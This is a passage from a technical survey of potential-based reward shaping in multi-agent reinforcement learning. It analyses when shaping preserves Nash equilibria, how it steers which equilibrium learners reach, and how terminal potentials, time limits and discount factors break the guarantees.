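| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| Player 1's better action in both cases | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

When the potential depends on player 1's own action, advice to defect makes cooperation the better choice in the shaped payoffs. As in the single-agent case, player 1 must add the potential back before comparing actions. For tabular Q-learning, this correction is enough to confirm the 2011 expectation. Devlin and Kudenko had already extended Wiewiora's starting-table proof to several agents by including every agent's actions and rewards in each recorded experience, and the proof for look-ahead advice extends in the same way. Agents that receive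 advice about their own actions therefore behave like unadvised agents that play the original game with different starting tables.

When the potential depends only on player 2's action, no correction is needed. Player 1 still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Candogan and colleagues call such payoff terms nonstrategic, because they depend only on what the other players do and so can't affect the equilibria. With look-ahead advice, the result extends to stochastic games. The advice adds up to $-\Phi_i(s_0,a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' first actions. Agent $i$ can't influence those actions because everyone acts at once.

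A plain bonus that depends on the other agents' actions would be less safe. It does no harm in a one-round game, but in a longer game an agent can steer the others into states where they will take the actions that earn it the bonus.

Garrido-Merchán calls it "essential" that each agent's potential depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions. The last column of the table shows that preserving the equilibria doesn't require this. It is required for a stronger property, that an agent's value shifts by the same amount under every joint policy. If player 2's potential mirrors player 1's in that column, mutual defection is still the equilibrium, but it is now the best outcome for both players, giving each of them 5, while mutual cooperation gives each only 3.

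A potential can also reward a combination of actions, which makes the potential harder to add back. Suppose agent 1's potential is 10 if both agents choose $a$ and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 doesn't know what its partner will do when it chooses, so it has to add the potential's average value. If the partner chooses $a$ half the time, the right amount to add for $a$ is 5. If the partner later chooses $a$ 90% of the time, the right amount rises to 9, and an agent that still adds 5 undervalues $a$ by 4.

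Look-back advice avoids this. The only term left after telescoping comes from a joint action the agents have already taken, so no later choice can change it, whatever the potential depends on. When agents compare complete returns, a deviation therefore gains an agent the same amount with shaping as without it. Agents that learn from one-step estimates can still go wrong, as a single agent can.

### What the guarantee for deep multi-agent learning covers

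In *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021) extended their single-agent actor-critic method to SAM, which uses potentials over all agents' observations and actions. During training, each agent has a critic that takes every agent's observations and actions as input. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observation, so the agents can act separately after training.

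With this arrangement, the training program can add back a joint-action potential. It has access to the whole joint action once the agents have taken it, so with look-ahead advice it can add the exact potential to the actor's learning signal. With look-back advice, the program adds nothing to that signal.

Their main result applies the bound from the single-agent theorem to each agent separately. At a point where training converges, let $J_i$ be agent $i$'s expected return in the original game and $\theta_i$ the parameters of its policy. Then

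$$\|\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i\| \le C_i\,\mathcal{E}_i$$

where $C_i$ limits how sharply the policy responds to its parameters and $\mathcal{E}_i$ is proportional to the critic's error.

An agent with an accurate critic therefore can't gain much from a small change to its policy, but a Nash equilibrium also rules out gains from large changes. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and its partner always cooperates. The gradient of the agent's payoff with respect to $\theta$ is $-2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.999$ this is only about −0.002, but the agent could still gain almost 2 by always defecting.

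The theorem makes the same assumptions about the critics as the single-agent version. It also assumes that each agent knows what the others did, and that the agents' policies keep every state reachable from every other. The updates keep each agent's parameters within a bounded set, but the proof ignores any effect of this limit on the stopping point. An agent that stops at the edge of the set could have a gradient larger than the theorem's bound. The proof is written for look-ahead advice, and the look-back version has the same problem with one-step estimates as the single-agent method.

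Xiao and colleagues tested SAM on three tasks in a two-dimensional world, where rewards were rare and neural networks controlled the agents. In one task, agents had to spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In another, agents had to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark it was. In the third, a group of predators chased a faster prey.

Few of the potentials in these tests depend on joint actions. One version of SAM used only the agents' positions, so its potentials depend only on the state and the 2011 theorems cover them. The other version added a penalty for moving in the wrong direction. In the two landmark tasks, this penalty depended only on the agent's own move. Only the predators' potential summed the directions of several agents, and the other predators' terms don't affect an agent's incentives.

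SAM improved the scores on all three tasks. Agents without it failed to cover even some of the landmarks, while agents with it covered them all. These results are evidence that SAM speeds up learning, but they don't show that it preserves equilibria, because the advice was good in every test and the experiments measured average scores instead of how much an agent could gain by deviating.

### Rewarding one agent for another's success

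A designer who wants two agents to cooperate might reward each one for how well the other does. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both payoffs, a player who cooperates gets 6 when the partner cooperates and 5 when the partner defects, while a player who defects gets 5 and 2 respectively. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does, and the only equilibrium changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

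This added reward is neither potential-based nor nonstrategic. A player who cooperates instead of defecting raises the partner's payoff from 0 to 3 if the partner cooperates and from 1 to 5 if the partner defects, so the added reward depends on the player's own action.

This example doesn't support the claim Garrido-Merchán draws from it, that potentials must ignore other agents' actions, because the sum adds a plain reward and not a difference of potentials. The accompanying practical advice is sound. Summing the payoffs may be the right engineering decision, but the designer should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it.

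Potential-based shaping can encourage cooperation only where cooperation is already an equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state can record what both players did in the last round. Suppose each player cooperates at the start and after mutual cooperation, and defects after anything else. A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 per round, instead of 3 per round. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, defecting doesn't increase the player's discounted return, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium. A potential that is higher after mutual cooperation encourages the players to cooperate without changing the equilibria, which still include permanent defection.

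### When agents can't see the whole state

Agents in a shared environment often see only part of it. Devlin and Kudenko wrote in 2011 that the same proofs apply if the potential depends on an agent's observation instead of the state. This is correct for returns, because the shaping rewards of agent $i$ add up to minus the potential of its first observation, which it receives before anyone acts. Because the agents don't know the state, an equilibrium here means that no agent can raise its expected return from the start of the game. Shaping lowers that return by the same average amount for every joint policy.

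The program must use the same observation on arrival and on departure. If a noisy sensor takes a new reading while an agent waits, and the program subtracts the potential of that new reading, it no longer cancels the potential added on arrival. The timing rule for dynamic potentials prevents the same error.

In a simulator, the designer can often let the potential depend on the full state, even though the agents can't observe it. The shaping terms still telescope over a complete return, but a learner that estimates values one step at a time can get them wrong. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent in a corridor with potential 0 chooses between two rooms that look identical to it. The potential, which depends on the hidden state, is 10 in room $x$ and 0 in room $y$. Both rooms lead to an exit with potential 0, and there is no task reward.

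| | Room $x$ | Room $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaping reward on entering | 9 | 0 |
| Shaping reward on leaving, discounted | −9 | 0 |
| Complete shaped return | 0 | 0 |
| One-step estimate, with both rooms equally common | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The agent has one table entry for both rooms. If it visits them equally often, that entry settles at −5, the average of −10 and 0. Room $x$ then seems to be worth $9 - 4.5 = 4.5$ and room $y$ $-4.5$. As the agent comes to prefer $x$, the shared entry falls, but the gap stays at 9. If room $y$ held a task reward whose value from the corridor was 5, the agent would still choose $x$.

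This problem doesn't arise when the critic receives every input the potential uses, as in SAM. It also doesn't arise when the potential depends only on the agent's observation, but then the potential must be the same for both rooms, so it can't help the agent choose which one to enter.

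## If the equilibria are preserved, why does shaping change which one the agents reach?

A game can have several Nash equilibria, and potential-based shaping preserves all of them. It can still change which one a group of learning agents reaches, and some equilibria are worse than others for every agent.

In the earlier stag hunt, a hunter who believes that the other will hunt stag with probability $p$ expects an average payoff of $4p$ from hunting stag and $3p + 2(1-p) = 2+p$ from hunting hare, so stag is better only if $p$ is above two thirds. If both hunters start with $p$ below two thirds, they both hunt hare, and each then sees the other do what it expected.

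Learning agents can get stuck in a similar way. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. When shaping changes which actions one agent tries, the others have different experiences and learn different policies, which changes what the first agent experiences. A single agent in a fixed environment can recover from a misleading start if it explores enough, because the best policy stays the same. In a game, the other agents may by then have adapted to its early behaviour and so changed its best response.

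A state potential can steer the agents in this way only if different equilibria take them through different states. The stag hunt has only one state, so a state potential has no effect on the hunters' choices.

### Shaping as a starting belief

In 2011, Devlin and Kudenko extended Wiewiora's starting-table result for static potentials to any number of independent learners. Agent $i$ still updates its own table using its own reward, so the induction works as before.

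Replacing a shaped agent with one that has the adjusted starting table therefore doesn't change what the other agents see, so the whole group learns in the same way.

An agent's starting Q-values are in effect its initial beliefs about what each state is worth. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 1998 result by Michael Wellman and Junling Hu that the joint policy a group learns is highly sensitive to such beliefs. Because of the equivalence, the joint policy must be just as sensitive to static potentials.

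### The coordination game in 2011

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this on the coordination game with a safe route, adapted from work by Craig Boutilier. From the starting state $s_1$, the first agent goes either to $s_2$, where the agents try to pick the same letter, or to the safe route, which gives a reward of 9. Matching letters lead to $s_4$, which gives a reward of 10, and different letters lead to $s_5$, which gives −10.

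The bad potential was the misleading one described earlier, with 5 for $s_1$, 10 for $s_2$ and 15 for $s_5$. The good potential assigned the 15 to $s_4$ instead of $s_5$. All other states had a potential of 0.

Treating these potentials as starting Q-values shows how they steer the agents. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the payoff arrives when the agents leave the final state. The table gives an agent's Q-value for each choice after its first update from those starting values.

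| Choice | No shaping | Good potential | Bad potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent goes to $s_2$ | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| First agent takes the safe route | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A letter that matched | 0 | 12.5 | 5 |
| A letter that didn't match | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |

Both potentials draw the first agent to $s_2$. With the good potential, the agents prefer a letter that has matched and soon learn that it gives a reward of 10. With the bad potential, they prefer letters that led to a mismatch and repeatedly receive −10. As the value of $s_5$ falls from 15 towards −10, their values for both letters fall too. The first agent switches to the safe route, and the pair then rarely has a chance to learn that matching gives a higher reward.

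Each group of agents played 100,000 episodes, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated every experiment 100 times.

| Agents | Coordinated on the same letter | Usual alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shaping | 72% | Safe route |
| Good potential | 100% | None |
| Bad potential | 0% | Safe route |

The bad potential left both agents with 9 per episode instead of 10, although it didn't change the equilibria. Shaping can therefore preserve the equilibria and still leave every agent worse off.

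Fast convergence wasn't a sign of a good outcome either. Agents with the bad potential settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took about 29,000 to settle. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were more likely to coordinate than unshaped agents ever were.

Devlin and Kudenko count the safe route as a third equilibrium, alongside the two ways of matching, but it is a best response only if the second agent would pick each letter in $s_2$ at least 5% of the time. If the second agent would always pick $a$, for example, the first agent could go to $s_2$, pick $a$ too and earn 10. Once exploration ends, a greedy agent usually prefers one letter, so agents on the safe route may not be in an equilibrium. The first agent may just be avoiding $s_2$ because it has a wrong estimate of that state's value and no longer tests it.

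### Random potentials in 2012

In the 2012 version of the experiment, where the potentials were random and never settled, unshaped agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. Devlin and Kudenko found that agents with either kind of random potential coordinated more often, even when the potentials favoured the mismatch state.

The unshaped results from the two years aren't comparable. The safe route gave a reward of 9 in 2011 and 5 in 2012. That change should have made coordination more attractive, so the drop from 72% to under 10% probably comes from the learning settings. The 2012 agents had 500 episodes instead of 100,000, and a learning rate of 0.5, at which one mismatch moves a Q-value halfway to its new target. The share of random moves started at 30% and shrank by 1% after every episode. Over a whole run, the first agent therefore made only about 30 random first moves, and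 about half would have repeated its preferred choice.

This may also explain why random potentials helped. They carried no useful advice, but they added noise of up to 50 points to Q-values in a game whose largest payoff is 10. The noise could have sent the first agent back to $s_2$ when it would otherwise have stopped going there. Increasing ordinary exploration might have had the same effect, so the experiment isn't evidence that random potentials are generally useful. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem on dynamic potentials doesn't determine whether they help or hurt learning in finite time, or by how much.

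For a single agent, Devlin and Kudenko expect the difference in behaviour between using a dynamic potential and initialising the Q-table to be temporary. With several agents, the difference can last because the group may have reached a different equilibrium in the meantime.

### Leading a partner to cooperate

One shaped agent can change the outcome for a group. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria. In their preliminary experiments, shaped agents led adaptive opponents to cooperate stably and also learned a best response to opponents with a fixed strategy. The better-known methods they compared did only one of these.

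Shaping doesn't change an agent's best policy against a fixed opponent, because the agent then faces an ordinary MDP. If the opponent always defects, an agent that explores enough still learns to defect, however much the potential favours cooperation. But if the opponent is also learning, it may respond to the agent's early cooperation by cooperating too, and the pair can then settle into the better equilibrium.

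### Robot football

KeepAway is a simulated football exercise in which a team of keepers tries to keep the ball from a team of takers with one fewer player. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) trained the takers with Sarsa. Even without shaping, these takers beat two earlier learning methods. With two takers against three keepers on a 20 by 20 pitch, they won the ball in 4.8 seconds on average.

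The shaped takers received a potential for staying apart, a potential for taking on different roles (one tackles while the others mark keepers), or both. On a 50 by 50 pitch, shaping made the takers' joint policy stabilise sooner, with both two and three takers. With three takers against four keepers, it also improved the final result. Each curve is an average of at least 25 runs.

The role-based potential depends on actions. Devlin and colleagues treated the learners as black boxes and only added a reward. If they used look-ahead advice and the takers didn't add the potential back when choosing actions, the guarantee doesn't cover the results for this potential. This problem doesn't affect the separation potential, which doesn't depend on actions.

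### Plans that conflict

Potentials can also come from a planner, a program that works out a sequence of high-level steps such as entering a room and taking a flag. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave each state a potential proportional to how far along the plan it was. An agent that left its plan kept the potential of the last planned state it had visited, so the potential is dynamic.

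Two agents had to collect six flags spread over several rooms and then go to a goal. When both arrived, each received a reward of 100 for every flag the pair had collected. In one group, the agents had joint plans that divided the flags between them. In another, each agent had an individual plan to collect all six flags, so the plans conflicted.

Over 30 runs, all the shaped groups did better than agents without shaping. Agents with joint plans consistently learned to collect all six flags. With individual plans, the first agent typically went straight to the goal while the second collected all the flags. The pair still earned the full reward of 600, but later, so discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ made it worth less. For instance, if sharing the work takes 60 steps, the reward is worth about 328 at the start, compared with 220 if one agent needs 100 steps.

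Neither agent can easily fix this alone, because both would have to change their routes. If the second agent still visits every room, the pair doesn't finish any sooner if the first agent picks up a flag along the way.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies:

- Starting all Q-values at 600, the largest possible reward, made the agents explore more. Agents with individual plans then often learned to share the work, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual significance threshold ($p=0.064$). With 12 flags, learning was so slow that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.
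- Plans with fewer contested flags made learning faster and, with Q-values that started at zero, also improved the final result. But making such plans requires some coordination in advance.
- A competitive reward got the first agent to collect flags, but the pair no longer collected all of them.

Adding a third agent to the 12-flag version reduced the conflict. The new agent started in the middle, so each agent was clearly closest to some of the flags, and agents with individual plans learned to divide the work reasonably.

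### Difference rewards

Plans require knowledge of the task. Another approach measures how much each agent contributes to the group. If 100 agents share one reward, an agent can't easily tell whether its own action made the reward go up. A difference reward compares the group's performance $G(z)$ with its performance without agent $i$:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ is the current situation, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$'s contribution. The subtraction removes much of the variation that the other agents cause.

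In a one-step game, the subtracted term depends only on what the other agents do, so difference rewards leave the equilibria unchanged. In a longer game, an agent's action can affect how well the others do later. Suppose agent 1 can either hold a door open, which lets agent 2 earn 10 for the team on the next step, or collect 1 for the team itself. Once agent 2 is through the door, the team would earn the 10 even without agent 1, so the difference reward for holding the door is $10-10=0$. The difference reward for collecting is 1, so agent 1 learns to collect the 1 instead of holding the door.

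Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with potentials in two ways:

- Counterfactual as potential (CaP) keeps the group reward $G$ and uses $G(z_{-i})$ as agent $i$'s potential. It preserves the equilibria of the original game. In the door example, the potential cancels over the episode, so agent 1 compares 10 with 1 and holds the door.
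- Difference rewards incorporating potential-based shaping (DRiP) replaces $G$ with the difference reward and adds a potential that the designer writes by hand. It preserves only the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may not be those of the original game.

In one test, 100 agents spread over five sections of a beach. A section with $x$ agents contributed $xe^{-x/7}$ to the group reward, which is highest at seven agents. An even split of 20 agents per section gives a total of about 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven agents in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, for a total of about 10.3.

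In the single-step version, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. However, its potential assigned agents to sections in close to the best arrangement, so the designer had solved most of the coordination problem in advance. CaP needed no such knowledge and did better than the group reward alone. In a five-step version, CaP also outperformed the group reward combined with the handmade potential.

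It isn't obvious why CaP helped on the beach, because an agent's own move can't change a potential that depends only on the other agents. The potential may have encouraged exploration. Subtracting it at the end of an episode lowers the Q-values of the sections where an agent often finishes, which makes the other sections look better.

A different handmade potential, which encouraged agents to join slightly overcrowded sections, lowered the final performance of agents that received the group reward. Shaping can therefore worsen the outcome for 100 agents as well as for two.

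In the second test, four agents had to observe four points in a grid. On the larger, 100 by 100 grid, DRiP with a potential that only encouraged agents to leave the centre did 196% better than difference rewards alone. But in both tests, agents saw only their own position, so none could influence how the others moved. Difference rewards therefore preserved the original equilibria, and the experiments couldn't show the kind of harm in the door example.

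### Newer ways to divide the credit

*MARS-RA* (2026) also turns agents' contributions into potentials. It scores the agents through multimodal comparisons and normalises the scores to show their relative strength. If the normalised scores add up to 1, one agent's score can rise only if another's falls, so using the scores directly as rewards could set teammates against each other. Using them as dynamic potentials with a terminal value of zero leaves the equilibria unchanged, provided that each score stays the same between arrival in a state and departure from it. *MARS-RA* also cites the 2015 claim that dynamic potentials can safely express any reward. Behboudian and colleagues later refuted that claim, but the potential in *MARS-RA* doesn't depend on it.

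The guarantee is less secure in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). Its method, TAR², divides the team's end-of-episode reward among time steps and agents. The proof treats each agent's portion as a difference of potentials, with $\gamma=1$. But the potential contains the episode's final reward $R$ and ends at the agent's total share of $R$ instead of zero, so the boundary term depends on what the agents do.

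In the formula for which invariance is claimed, an agent's total reward is $R$ plus its share of $R$. The table compares two possible outcomes for one agent.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team reward | 10 | 9 |
| Agent's share | 20% | 50% |
| Agent's total | 12 | 13.5 |

The agent prefers B, although A is better for the team. If the agent's share were the same in every episode, dividing the reward would only rescale its total and preserve the order of preference, but the proof doesn't require a constant share. The algorithm in the related paper *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also multiplies its weights by the episode's actual reward.

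Kapoor and colleagues report results for one task, a simulated battle of five marines against six. TAR² did better than the other methods for redistributing the final reward, but worse than a hand-designed reward for damage and kills. These results support using TAR² to speed up learning, but they don't show that it preserves the best policy.

*ARMS* (2026) instead shows that a new reward preserves the equilibria if it ranks all trajectories in the same order as the original, provided that the environment and the other agents' policies are deterministic. In the 2012 coordination game, raising the payoff for a mismatch from −10 to 4 keeps the order of the three outcomes. But if the second agent picks its letter by coin toss, the change raises the value of going to $s_2$ from 0 to 7, so the first agent's best response changes from the safe route, worth 5, to $s_2$. Potential-based shaping doesn't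 have this limitation, because it preserves the size of every gain as well as the order of the outcomes.

### Potentials from a vision model

A designer may want to choose an equilibrium for its style as well as its score. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 11 simulated footballers rewarded only for goals. Without shaping, the usual learning algorithms often produced teams in which one player dribbled towards the goal while the others stood in a corner or ran to the sideline.

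To encourage more recognisable football, they drew the state of the game as an image and used CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text. The potential was CLIP's similarity score between the image and an instruction, such as one describing a coordinated attack. Every 50 rounds of training, a larger vision-language model processed a replay and selected the next instruction from a list.

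The proof covers one fixed instruction with a terminal potential of zero. It extends easily to instructions that change between episodes, because the potential is still static within each episode. A change during an episode would have to follow the timing rule for dynamic potentials.

After about 28 million steps against the harder opponent, the shaped team won more often than teams trained with any of three standard algorithms or with a potential based on the ball's position. It also did better on measures such as passing and shooting. Against the easier opponent, it learned more slowly than most of the others but finished with the highest win rate.

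If the guarantee holds, shaping can only help the team find a style of play that was already an equilibrium. It can't make passing worthwhile in a simulator where dribbling alone is always better. The guarantee also doesn't determine how strong the shaping should be, since multiplying a potential by any constant leaves the equilibria unchanged. Ma and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The team did best with 0.5 and had a low win rate with 1.

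## How do episode endings and discount factors break the guarantee?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the potential is zero where an episode ends and that the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the learner. Both conditions are easy to get wrong in a program, and either mistake can change the best policy.

If an episode ends at step $N$ with task return $U$, telescoping gives the shaped return

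$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions affect where and when the episode ends, and therefore the boundary term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this term can change the optimal policy.

### Two exits

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent starts in a state with potential 0, one step from two exits. One exit gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0, and the other gives no reward and has potential 2.

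| | Paying exit | Empty exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | 1 | 0 |
| Shaping reward | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| Shaped return | 1 | 1.8 |
| Shaped return with both exit potentials set to 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Grześ's example, one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever $1000\gamma > 100 + 10\gamma$, which holds for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

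The usual remedy, setting $\Phi(s_N) = 0$, makes the shaping reward on the last step $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$.

Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't work. Grześ proposed this in his 2010 doctoral thesis and withdrew it in 2017 because it only moves the problem back one step. If each exit has a corridor in front of it, with potential 0 before the rewarded exit and 2 before the empty one, then without a final shaping reward the rewarded route is worth $0.9\times1 = 0.9$ and the empty route is worth $0.9\times2 = 1.8$.

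Giving every exit the same non-zero potential doesn't work either if the task is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 10 at every exit, the boundary term is 9 if the agent exits after one step and 7.29 if it exits after three. The agent would therefore skip a detour that added two steps and raised its task return by less than 1.71.

A constant bonus on every step causes the opposite problem. In an endless task, it is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that it can change the optimal policy in a task with terminal states. With $\gamma=0.9$, a bonus of 1 per step corresponds to a potential of −10, so shaping with a terminal potential of 0 would give a bonus of 10 on the last step. An agent that receives only 1 on that step has a reason to put off finishing.

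### A new equilibrium

The same mistake can change the equilibria of a game. Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 paper uses a coordination game in which two agents try to pick the same letter. Grześ stopped this game after two steps, so that an episode can end in the mismatch state. He gave that state a large potential $M$ and every other state a potential of 0.

With $M = 30$ and no discounting, a mismatch is worth $-10+30 = 20$, compared with 10 for a match. Picking different letters is now an equilibrium, and picking the same letter no longer is, because either agent would gain 10 by switching. According to Grześ, Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 proof doesn't account for terminal potentials, and Lu and colleagues mention the condition without justifying it.

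### Side effects of the zero

Setting terminal potentials to zero preserves the optimal policy, but it can still mislead an agent early in training. Designers often use the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential. Any ending then raises the potential to zero, so the agent gets a positive shaping reward even when the episode ends in failure.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this in a 9 by 9 grid containing a line of lava with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12.

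Over a complete episode, shaping adds the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so it never makes dying the better plan. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal hasn't learned this. This potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

Positive potentials have the reverse problem, because the last step then subtracts $\Phi(s_{N-1})$ from the agent's reward. If this penalty is larger than the reward for reaching the goal, the agent receives a negative reward for stepping into the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* therefore keeps the potential below 0.9 in tasks where the goal gives a reward of 1.

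### Potentials that a program learns

A designer who writes a potential by hand can set it to zero at the end of an episode. A learned potential is not necessarily zero there, so, as Bahrpeyma stresses, the program has to set it to zero explicitly.

In the vision-language method, a network scores images of the task, and a sigmoid function maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. This value is always above 0, so training cannot make the network assign terminal states the required potential of 0. The program therefore overrides the network and sets these potentials to 0. Without the override, a network that had learned to recognise progress would reward an agent for failing close to the goal.

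A dynamic potential needs both the timing rule and the same terminal override. Bahrpeyma's statement of the dynamic theorem requires a terminal potential that is fixed independently of the preceding action, "conventionally at zero". But in a discounted task with episodes of different lengths, it has to be zero, because any other constant rewards the agent for ending early or late.

### When a time limit cuts the episode short

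Many training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for learning environments, distinguishes two kinds of ending. Termination happens when the agent reaches a certain state, such as a goal, after which no further rewards can follow. Truncation happens when time runs out, although the task could have continued.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish time limits that belong to the task, like the final whistle in a football match, from limits that exist only to give the agent more varied experience. For the second kind, they recommend bootstrapping, in which the learner adds the estimated value of the last state to its final reward, as if the episode had gone on. With this method, an agent trained on a simulated hopping robot in 200-step episodes learned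 to hop for at least a million steps.

Researchers disagree about what the potential should be at such a cut. Grześ requires it to be zero wherever a trajectory stops, as does *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compute it as usual when an episode reaches their 324-step limit. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the learner bootstraps.

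A learner with accurate shaped values estimates the last state at $V(s_N) - \Phi(s_N)$, where $V$ is the value without shaping. If it bootstraps from this estimate and the program uses the ordinary potential, the total is

$$U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^N\big[V(s_N) - \Phi(s_N)\big] = U + \gamma^N V(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The estimate already includes the deduction that the agent would have received on its next step, so the boundary term cancels. If the program also sets the potential to zero, it subtracts the potential twice.

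In the next table, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the program cuts the episode after one step with no task reward. The agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 5 and true value 6, so the second state's shaped value is $6 - 5 = 1$. The correct total is $0.9\times6 = 5.4$ if the task itself continues after the cut and 0 if it ends there.

| Potential at the cut | Bootstraps? | Shaping reward + later value | Correct for |
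| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Yes | 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 | A task that continues |
| Zero | No | 0 + 0 = 0 | A task that ends |
| Ordinary | No | 4.5 + 0 = 4.5 | Neither |
| Zero | Yes | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | Neither |

When training cuts an episode short before it reaches a terminal state, the program should keep the last state's ordinary potential and bootstrap from that state's estimated value. Grześ's rule is correct for the returns he analyses, which stop at the cut, but it gives the wrong shaping reward to a learner that bootstraps there.

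When the deadline is part of the task, the potential should be zero at the deadline and the learner shouldn't bootstrap there. Pardo and colleagues add that the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of their examples, a jump gives a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap, where every later step gives −1, so the agent should jump just before time runs out. An agent that doesn't know the time left can't learn to do this. Shaping adds to the problem, because such an agent also can't predict when the final potential will be deducted.

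If a program keeps the ordinary potential but doesn't bootstrap, it biases each policy's return by at most $\gamma^N\max|\Phi|$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 324 steps, Khabibullaev and Dandekar put the factor $\gamma^N$ at about 0.04. With a limit of 50 steps, the factor would be about 0.61.

Training programs often store episodes back to back, which can cause another error. According to *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for this kind of calculation, the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the next episode, so the program has to supply the value of the true last state separately. The same applies to the potential. At the end of an episode, a program that reads $\Phi(s')$ from the next stored state will use the potential of the new episode's first state.

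### Keeping the boundary term on purpose

Some researchers accept a changed objective in return for faster learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward is at the goal. With zero terminal potentials, all episodes from the same start that miss the goal have the same shaped return, whether the agent nearly reached it or never moved. The method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end so that a near miss earns a higher return, but this means the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

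The boundary term can also guide exploration without changing the final policy. The R-max algorithm plans with a learned model of the environment and assumes that any state it hasn't tried often enough is extremely valuable. Its plans stop at the first such unknown state, so Grześ treats these states as endings. If their potentials were all zero, shaping would not affect where R-max explores. If two equally distant unknown states had potentials of 0 and 5, R-max would go to the second one first. Grześ proves that R-max remains optimistic as long as unknown states have potentials of at least zero and true terminal states have a potential of exactly zero. Once R-max has tried a state often enough, that state's potential no longer matters.

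### Shaping with the wrong discount factor

A designer may write the shaping reward as the plain change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and train a learner that discounts by $\gamma$. This reward is the correct one plus a leftover:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets telescopes as usual. Over an endless trajectory, the total shaping reward is therefore

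$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\Phi(s_{k+1})$$

The agent earns a bonus of $(1-\gamma)$ times the potential of each state it enters. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying forever in states with potential 10 earns 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of $0.5/(1-0.95) = 10$.

This brings back the problem of the robot that stays by the ball. Suppose the robot starts at potential 0 and can reach the ball, which has potential 10, in one step. On the next step it can score, which earns a reward of $G$ and ends the episode at potential 0.

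| Plan | Shaping with 0.95 | Shaping with 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the ball and stay there | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the ball and score | $0.95G$ | $0.5 + 0.95G$ |

With the correct discount factor, any positive reward makes scoring worthwhile, but with a factor of 1 the robot never shoots if a goal is worth less than 10.

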